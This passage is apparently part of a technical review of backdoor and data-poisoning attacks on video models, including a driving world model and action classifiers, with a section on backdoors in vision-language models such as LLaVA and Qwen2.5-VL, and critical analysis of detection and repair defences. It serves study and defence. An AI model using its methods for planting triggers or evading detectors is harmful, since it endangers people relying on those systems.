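*BadDreamer* describes an attack on a driving world model, which receives four frames from a car's front camera and generates the next four. A second model plans the car's path using the features from which the world model generates those frames. The trigger is an oncoming delivery rider in yellow. In the poisoned training sequences, the rider appears in the first four frames and is missing from the next four, so the world model learns to predict an empty road.

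This task has no class label to falsify. The researchers edited the rider into the first half of a real driving sequence and left the second half unchanged, so the false training target is real footage. Unlike the attack on SAM2, this one needs no special training procedure. The attacker only contributes sequences, and the planning model learns from clean data.

The researchers counted an attack as successful if the rider was absent from all four predicted frames. The strict test used only sequences with the rider in all four input frames. The looser test also included sequences with the rider in only some of them.

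| Share of training sequences poisoned | Strict test (%) | Looser test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 11.3 |
| 2.5% | 86.2 | 77.6 |
| 5% | 92.5 | 78.4 |

*BadDreamer* interprets the higher success in the strict test as a sign that the backdoor responds to a trigger that persists over time. However, the unpoisoned model also lost the rider more often in the strict test, which weakens this argument. With the unpoisoned model's rates subtracted, poisoning at 5% added 73.7 percentage points in the strict test and 67.1 in the looser one. At 2.5%, the increases were almost equal, at 67.4 and 66.3 points.

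The researchers also counted how often the world model erased the rider and the planner then failed to yield, and these planning results fit their interpretation better. With 5% poisoning, this happened in 86.2% of strict cases and 64.8% of looser ones, compared with 12.5% and 5.7% for the clean system. Poisoning therefore raised the rate by about 15 percentage points more in the strict cases than in the looser ones.

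Even so, the looser test mixes sequences with different numbers of triggered frames, so it can't show how many frames the backdoor needs. The samples also seem small. Eight of the nine rates in the strict test are multiples of one eightieth, which suggests about 80 test cases. With that many cases, a rate of 92.5% would have a margin of error of roughly six points.

The backdoor was fairly specific to the yellow rider. A rider in blue disappeared from the prediction 34.2% of the time and a yellow bicycle 39.9%. Both figures are far below 92.5%, but they are about twice the rate at which the clean model missed the yellow rider. Without clean-model results for the blue rider and the bicycle, it is unclear how many of these disappearances came from accidental activation of the backdoor, like the "collateral damage" Li and colleagues found in action classifiers.

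*BadDreamer* calls the rider a physical trigger, but the researchers edited the rider into the footage instead of filming one. They matched it to the weather, light and distance in each scene, which makes the test more realistic than one using a fixed square in a corner. They measured only the planned path and did not drive a real or simulated car along it. The finding most likely to carry over to action recognition is that a video model can learn to react to an ordinary-looking object whose size and position change from frame to frame.

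### Language models that take video

Some language models can now answer questions about a video, including what a person in it is doing, so they could do some of the work of action classifiers. Nobody appears to have published a test of training such a model on poisoned clips. The closest evidence comes from language models that take still images as input.

*BackdoorVLM* poisoned about 1% of the examples used to fine-tune two of these models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. Each example combined an image, a question and an answer. In one set of tests, the trigger was meant to make the model refuse to answer. A text trigger worked almost every time on both models. An image blended into the picture worked 97.3% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 and 64.3% on Qwen2.5-VL, while a patch worked 0.0% and 5.2% of the time, respectively. When the poisoned examples contained both a text trigger and an image trigger,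 the models relied mainly on the text.

This resembles the result for SAM2. Both models take a second input from the user, a question or a mark, that strongly shapes the output, and a plain patch in the picture has to compete with it. An action classifier takes no such input, so its vulnerability to a patch is a poor guide to how a video-language model would respond, at least at low poisoning rates. Repeating a patch over many frames might strengthen its effect, but this has not been tested.

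Checking only the video data might not protect such a model either. *Under the Skin* (2026) reports that a backdoor planted through one type of input can be activated through another, because the model converts both into the same internal features. The experiments covered several current models, including Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma-3, with triggers in text and images. If the effect extends to video, an attacker could plant a backdoor through captions or images and activate it with a video.

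A change of setting can also weaken these backdoors, as it does with simpler image models. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift* (2024) varied the style of the images and the amount of detail in the text, and found that attacks often weakened when the test data differed from the poisoned training data. Triggers that did not depend on a particular kind of image or model remained more effective. Moving from edited YouTube clips to a live camera would also make the test data differ from the training data.

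*BadVideo* describes a backdoor attack on models that generate video from text. The attacker hides content in parts of the scene that the user's text doesn't specify, such as the background. Since these models don't classify video, the attack provides almost no evidence about whether a trigger in a clip could mislead an action classifier.

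## Finding and removing a planted trigger

A victim can look for a backdoor in the training data, in the trained model or in the clips that arrive once the model is in use. The victim can also try to repair the model without searching for a backdoor first. Someone who buys a finished model from a hired trainer never sees the poisoned clips, so only a victim who trains on contributed video has all of these options.

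Most tests of defences on video come from the papers that introduced the attacks. The researchers wanted to show that their attacks get past defences, and they tested defences designed for still images, often with the settings recommended for images. A defence's success in these tests is therefore more informative than a failure.

### Filtering the training data

Counting the clips in each class exposes heavy relabelling, because 950 relabelled clips make the target class of UCF-101 about ten times its normal size. A clean-label attack leaves the counts unchanged. To find it, a defender can train a model on the suspect data and compare the features it computes for clips with the same label.

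Spectral signatures, a method from 2018, looks for outliers among those features. The defender takes all the clips in one class, finds the direction d in which their features vary most, and gives each clip v the score

score = ((F(v) − μ)·d)²

where F(v) is the clip's list of features and μ is the average for the class. The defender removes the clips with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest.

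For example, suppose the clean clips in a class all lie at 0 along d and the trigger moves a clip to 10. If 30 of 101 clips carry the trigger, the average is about 3. A poisoned clip scores about 49 and a clean one about 9, so the filter removes the poisoned clips.

Zhao and colleagues tried the filter on their own attack, with 30 poisoned and 71 clean clips of "ApplyEyeMakeup".

| What the poisoned clips contained | Poisoned clips removed (of 30) | Clean clips removed (of 71) |
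|---|---|---|
| Universal adversarial trigger and disturbance | 28 | 2 |
| Trigger only | 29 | 1 |
| Disturbance only | 12 | 18 |

The trigger is what makes the poisoned clips detectable. On clips that contained the disturbance but no trigger, the filter did only slightly better than chance, since removing 30 clips at random would catch about nine poisoned ones.

Zhao and colleagues reply that their attack still succeeds more than 40% of the time when less than 1% of the data is poisoned. But they don't report training a new model on the 71 clips that the filter left in the class, two of which (2.8%) were poisoned, so this result doesn't show that the attack would survive the filter. If the trigger still worked on such a model, most of its effect would probably come from its resemblance to the target class, because the filter had removed nearly all of the poison.

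The loss of only two clean clips also understates how many a real defender would lose. In all three tests, the filter was applied to the right class and removed exactly as many clips as the attacker had poisoned, but a real defender knows neither the class nor the number. Removing 30 clips from each of UCF-101's 101 classes would discard 3,030 of the 9,537 training clips, almost a third of the dataset, to catch 28 poisoned ones. Removing ten per class would still discard about 1,000 clean clips and leave at least 20 poisoned ones.

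The filter also works only if poisoned clips are a minority in their class. If 950 relabelled clips are added to 101 genuine ones, the average in the example moves to about 9. A poisoned clip then scores about 1 and a genuine one about 81, so the defender would throw out the genuine make-up videos.

#### Activation clustering

Activation clustering has a similar weakness. The defender splits the clips of one class into two groups by feature similarity, then measures how well the groups separate using a score called the silhouette. A clip's silhouette is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, where a is its average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the other. If a = 2 and b = 8, the silhouette is 0.75. In Li and colleagues' version, the defender treats the smaller group as poisoned if the average silhouette is above 0.1.

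The two laboratories that tried this on UCF-101 got similar results for the stripes but conflicting results for the patch and the frame-by-frame frequency change. Hammoud and colleagues found about 34% of the poisoned clips when the trigger was the patch, the stripes or the frame-by-frame frequency change, but none when it was frame lag or motion blur. Li and colleagues found 34.9% with the stripes and 22.3% with warping, but none with the patch, blending, either kind of frequency trigger or any other trigger they tried.

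Hammoud and colleagues compared the groups with clips they knew to be clean, whereas Li and colleagues flagged the smaller group. Li's team had poisoned 20% of the training set, so about 1,900 of the roughly 2,000 clips in the target class were poisoned. Because the smaller group can hold at most half of the class, their rule could have caught at most about 53% of the poisoned clips. If the method had separated the two kinds of clip perfectly, it would have flagged only the genuine ones. The zeros are therefore weak evidence about whether the poisoned clips had distinctive features.

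Neither version would have helped much. Hammoud and colleagues removed 13% to 15% of the clean clips, even for the two triggers where they caught no poisoned ones. At their rates for the patch, a full UCF-101 training set with 10% of its clips poisoned would lose about 320 poisoned clips and 1,220 clean ones, which would lower the poisoning rate only to 7.9%.

### Searching the model for a trigger

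Neural Cleanse, from 2019, needs the model and some clean clips but not the training data. For each class c, the defender searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign clips of other classes to c. In symbols, the search looks for a pattern p and a mask m that minimise

Σ −log p(c | x̃_i) + λ·|m|

where x̃_i is clip i with the pattern pasted in, |m| is the size of the mask and λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches. The first part is the loss that Zhao and colleagues used to compute their trigger. If the model has a backdoor, the target class should need a much smaller patch than the others.

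The anomaly index measures how far a class stands out. Li and colleagues compute it from the reciprocal of each trigger's size:

index = |r − median| / MAD

Here r is the reciprocal for one class, and MAD is the median absolute deviation, the middle value of all the classes' distances from the median. An index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor.

Suppose the smallest triggers for five classes have sizes of 125, 111, 100, 91 and 25. Their reciprocals, in thousandths, are 8, 9, 10, 11 and 40. The median is 10, and the distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 30, which have a median of 1. Dividing 30 by 1 gives the fifth class an index of 30, although its trigger is a quarter of the typical size. The index can be very large simply because the other classes have triggers of similar size. Since the formula ignores the direction of the difference, a class that needs an unusually large trigger can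 also exceed the threshold.

#### The cost on video

A trigger for one colour frame of 224 × 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If the trigger can differ in each of 32 frames, it has 4,816,896 values. Hammoud and colleagues thought that searching for such a trigger would take too much computation and be too hard to solve, so they left out Neural Cleanse and similar methods. The defender also has to repeat the search for each class, which on UCF-101 means optimising about 486 million values in total. Each step requires running a video network on a batch of clips.

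To reduce computation, the defender could use the same pattern in every frame, which brings the search back to 150,528 values per class. This could represent a fixed patch, but not flicker or any other change over time.

Li and colleagues reduced the computation by searching only ten of the 101 classes, including the true target. They tested SlowFast with Neural Cleanse and two related methods, PT-RED and TABOR. The table gives the anomaly index of the target class.

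| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | PT-RED | TABOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 134.1 | 13.5 | 7.2 |
| Blending | 173.1 | 9.6 | 18.7 |
| Stripes | 269.2 | 2.3 | 15.5 |
| Warping | 166.7 | 23.5 | 120.6 |
| Frequency change in each frame | 3.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Frequency pattern over the whole clip | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

Li and colleagues write that the methods detected every attack except their own, but TABOR also narrowly missed one other, the frame-by-frame frequency change, with a score of 1.9, just below the threshold. The table covers only the true target class, so it doesn't show how often the methods would flag a harmless class or a clean model.

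The indices are high for blending, stripes and warping, even though none of these triggers is a patch, because the search only has to find some small change that leads to the target class. That change need not be the attacker's trigger, since a backdoor often responds to patterns other than the one used in training.

All three methods failed against the frequency pattern over the whole clip, which Li and colleagues attribute to the pattern's spread over time. They also considered UNICORN, a method that searches for both the trigger and the kind of transform behind it, but judged that it needed too much computation for video. They argue that even a defender who knew the transform would have trouble, because the range of possible frequencies is infinite. Under the standard Fourier transform, however, the number to search is large but finite, since a 32-frame clip has 32 time indices and about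 1.6 million components per colour.

#### A trigger that already works

Zhao and colleagues also tested Neural Cleanse on I3D with their universal adversarial trigger, and the index stayed below 2. They argue that the target class didn't stand out because the patches the search found affected the network's features similarly to their own trigger.

Neural Cleanse's failure to detect the attack fits the doubt about how much of the attack is a backdoor. The method assumes that only a large change to the input will make a clean model confuse one class with another, but a universal adversarial trigger exists because a small change can be enough. If the search can find such a patch for many classes, the target class looks normal. Neural Cleanse may have missed the attack because the backdoor is well hidden, or because training added too little to the trigger's existing effect for the method to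 detect.

Defenses have failed in similar ways on other types of models. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) tested Neural Cleanse on image models, using a trigger that changed the whole picture in a way that depended on the picture's content. Neural Cleanse gave clean and backdoored models similar scores, all below 2. *CBV* (2026) attacked models that process images and text, using a universal adversarial pattern as the trigger. TIJO, which reconstructs the image and text parts of a trigger together, found only about 30% of the backdoors.

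Zheng and colleagues did not test trigger reconstruction against their attack on skeleton data because the two are incompatible. Their trigger is a body movement that changes the angles of connected joints over many frames, and it has no fixed pattern that a search could paste into a clip.

### Checking the incoming clip

STRIP, also from 2019, checks each clip when it reaches the model. The defender blends the clip with several clean ones and looks at the model's predictions. Blending two ordinary actions should make the predictions less certain, but if the clip contains a strong trigger, the model should keep predicting the target class whatever the defender mixes in.

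Entropy, −Σ p·log p summed over all classes, measures confusion. For 101 classes, it is 4.6 if all classes are equally likely and about 0.2 if one class has a probability of 0.98 and the others share the rest. The defender flags clips whose entropy stays low.

Li and colleagues set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 15% of clean clips. At that setting, STRIP caught 93.5% of clips with the patch, 96.8% with blending and 98.8% with the stripes. It caught only 24.5% with warping, 24.9% with the frame-by-frame frequency change and 25.7% with the frequency pattern over the whole clip. For these faint triggers, STRIP was about ten percentage points better than flagging 15% of clips at random.

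Even at the high detection rates, STRIP would be hard to use on a busy camera. If ten of 10,000 clips contained the patch, it would catch about nine of them and raise about 1,500 false alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but Li and colleagues don't report how many triggered clips it would miss.

In Hammoud and colleagues' tests, STRIP detected the patch and the frame-by-frame frequency change but missed the natural-looking faults, whose entropies were close to those of clean clips. The two laboratories therefore agree that STRIP can detect the patch but disagree about the frequency change.

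The strength of the backdoor may explain the difference. In the two-feature model, blending a triggered archery clip half and half with an ordinary clip leaves a content score of about −4 and cuts the trigger signal from 1 to 0.5. With a trigger weight of 8, the total is 0 and the probability of the target class is 0.5, so the prediction is uncertain. With a weight of 16, the total is +4 and the probability is 0.98. The frequency change succeeded more often with Hammoud and colleagues' I3D than with Li and colleagues' SlowFast, which suggests that the SlowFast backdoor was weaker and easier to suppress by blending. The added frequencies may also have differed in strength.

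STRIP also failed on the skeleton models. Zheng and colleagues poisoned 2% of the whole training set and found that clean and triggered sequences had similar entropies.

### Repairing a model

A defender who suspects a backdoor but can't find it may still try to remove it. Li and colleagues tested four removal methods, again with SlowFast on UCF-101.

Pruning removes neurons that clean clips hardly activate, on the assumption that the backdoor uses them. This should disable the backdoor with little loss of accuracy. In one study, researchers removed 10% of the neurons in one layer.

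In distillation, the defender first trains a copy of the suspect model further on clean clips. The defender then trains the suspect model to reproduce the copy's internal features on clean clips, which should preserve the features needed to recognize actions and weaken those that respond to the trigger.

In the repair version of Neural Cleanse, the defender adds a reconstructed trigger to some clean clips, keeps the correct labels and continues training, which weakens the link between the trigger and the target class. Li and colleagues added the triggers from PT-RED to 30% of the defender's clips.

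The last method changes the training. The model first learns features without labels, so a false label cannot link the trigger to the target class at this stage. It then learns to classify.

Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the clean accuracy, in percent.

| Trigger | No repair | Pruning | Distillation | Training on reconstructed triggers | Altered training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
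| Patch | 98.6 / 83.5 | 61.7 / 83.0 | 98.3 / 82.2 | 49.3 / 77.4 | 99.7 / 31.8 |
| Blending | 99.4 / 83.3 | 92.9 / 83.1 | 99.9 / 64.5 | 84.9 / 77.8 | 99.6 / 39.4 |
| Stripes | 99.9 / 83.8 | 96.8 / 83.4 | 99.9 / 80.1 | 22.9 / 80.8 | 99.9 / 37.2 |
| Warping | 95.3 / 82.0 | 89.7 / 80.8 | 2.1 / 80.5 | 1.1 / 80.8 | 50.1 / 46.9 |
| Frequency change in each frame | 83.4 / 76.6 | 8.0 / 79.7 | 1.2 / 83.1 | 0.7 / 75.8 | 68.7 / 22.2 |
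| Frequency pattern over the whole clip | 97.9 / 81.0 | 86.8 / 80.8 | 86.1 / 75.4 | 97.9 / 81.0 | 97.3 / 41.9 |

A trigger that is easy to find can be hard to remove. STRIP caught over 90% of clips with the patch, but the patch still worked on about half of clips after the best repair. STRIP missed most clips with warping, yet distillation almost eliminated that backdoor and lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points. A victim could therefore partly counter most of the frame-wise triggers by combining methods.

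Only the frequency pattern over the whole clip largely withstood both detection and repair. This is the best evidence for Li and colleagues' claim that their attack is harder to defend against, though it comes from one network and one dataset. The repair result is also doubtful, because both figures for this attack are identical before and after training on reconstructed triggers, and further training would normally change them at least slightly. Perhaps the researchers skipped the repair because the detector had not flagged the class.

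The test of altered training was not fair. To save computation, Li and colleagues trained the model for five passes over the data to predict how far a video had been rotated, then trained only the final layers for another five. They skipped a further stage of the original method, in which the defender identifies the examples with trustworthy labels and trains the whole network on them, so nothing filtered out the false labels. The model's accuracy on clean videos was 22% to 47%, which suggests that it had not learned the task properly, and the paper gives no result for the same training on clean data.

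#### Pruning in other tests

Hammoud and colleagues found pruning less effective than it appears in Li and colleagues' table. On Kinetics-Sounds, they removed more and more of the neurons least active on clean clips. Clean accuracy eventually fell to chance, while the attack success rate stayed very high for both image triggers and natural-looking faults.

The backdoor evidently did not depend on a few idle neurons. But the results after heavy pruning need careful interpretation, because a network so damaged by pruning that it assigned every clip to the target class would produce nearly the same figures.

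Zheng and colleagues used CLP, which removes the channels whose output can change most when the input changes slightly. With 2% of the training set poisoned, CLP lowered the attack's success rate on one skeleton network only from 99.20% to 99.05%. They also tried D-BR, which sorts the training examples into clean, poisoned and uncertain groups, then trains the model to forget the poisoned ones. Across three networks and three poisoning rates, D-BR lowered the success rate by at most about three percentage points.

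### Defences from 2024 to 2026

At the end of 2026, there still seems to be no backdoor defence designed for action recognition and tested on ordinary video clips. The closest recent tests are in *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models*, from December 2025. The researchers applied five defences to SAM2 after their two-stage attack: spectral signatures, STRIP, pruning, further training on clean data, and PGBD, which adjusts the network's internal features.

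When the user marked the object with a point, the attack succeeded on 93.0% of frames without a defence and on 91.5% to 98.2% with one. Training on clean data equal to 10% of the original dataset raised the success rate to 97.8%. When the user supplied a box, the same training raised the success rate from 92.2% to 98.4% and lowered the quality of the outlines on clean video from 0.59 to 0.49.

Some of the defences may have made the backdoor harder to notice, because a victim who judged the repair by performance on clean video would have thought it had worked. With point marks, spectral signatures and STRIP raised the quality of the poisoned model's outlines from 0.38 to 0.55 and 0.57 respectively, slightly above the clean model's, but the attack still succeeded on 97.9% of frames.

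These results apply only partly to action recognition. SAM2 returns an outline instead of class probabilities, so the researchers had to adapt methods that depend on classes. The two-stage attack also requires control over training.

Other recent work tries to clean the input instead of rejecting it. *SemPurify* (2026) points out that a detector leaves the trigger in place, so the user has to discard a flagged example even when it is important. A security system has this problem if the flagged clip shows an intruder. Earlier purifiers could alter an image's details or meaning, so *SemPurify* extracts information about that meaning at several levels and uses it to guide the restoration.

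*ODPure* (2026) applies the idea to object detectors, which find several objects in one picture. It starts from the premise that some kinds of corruption, such as blur, can damage a trigger more than they damage the objects, so the method corrupts the image and then reconstructs it.

Blurring each frame would probably weaken a small patch on video too, but not a wave of brightness, which affects the whole frame equally. If the attacker used motion blur as the trigger, blurring the frames might activate the backdoor. A video purifier would also have to restore neighbouring frames consistently, because the classifier could treat small differences between them as movement.

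*Correction-based Defense Against Adversarial Video Attacks via Discretization-Enhanced Video Compressive Sensing* (Song, Cong and colleagues, 2024) describes SECVID, a video defence designed for adversarial examples rather than backdoors. SECVID transforms each video before the recognition model receives it and needs no prior knowledge of the attack. It might weaken the trigger used by Zhao and colleagues, which they produced by a search against a clean model. There is less reason to expect it to stop a trigger that works only because the model learned it.

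### Measures that need no detector

A victim can make poisoning harder without knowing what the trigger looks like, for example by recording who supplied each clip and keeping a hash of the file that the curators checked. If a reviewer finds one false label, the victim can use the record to remove every clip from the same contributor.

Limiting the number of clips per contributor would also help against relabelling, but the limit would have to be low. About 95 relabelled clips were enough to backdoor R(2+1)D, and Zhao and colleagues' clean-label attack used only 30. An attacker could still get round the limit by using several accounts.

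Reviewers can often detect relabelled clips by checking a small sample from each class, because the relabelled clips all end up in one class. Suppose a reviewer watches three random clips from each of UCF-101's 101 classes, or 303 in total. If the target class contains 101 genuine clips and 950 relabelled ones, the chance that all three clips from that class are genuine is about 0.1%. With 95 relabelled clips, the chance is about 14%, and watching more clips would reduce it further. In a clean-label attack the labels are correct, so reviewers would also have to look for strange patches, flicker and textures.

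Neither measure protects someone who buys a finished model. For this case, Hammoud and colleagues suggest outsourcing only the most expensive part, such as the video network, then training an audio network in-house and combining the two networks' outputs (late fusion). In their tests, the attack still succeeded on most clips with a video trigger, and the method helps only if the attacker has no influence on the in-house network.
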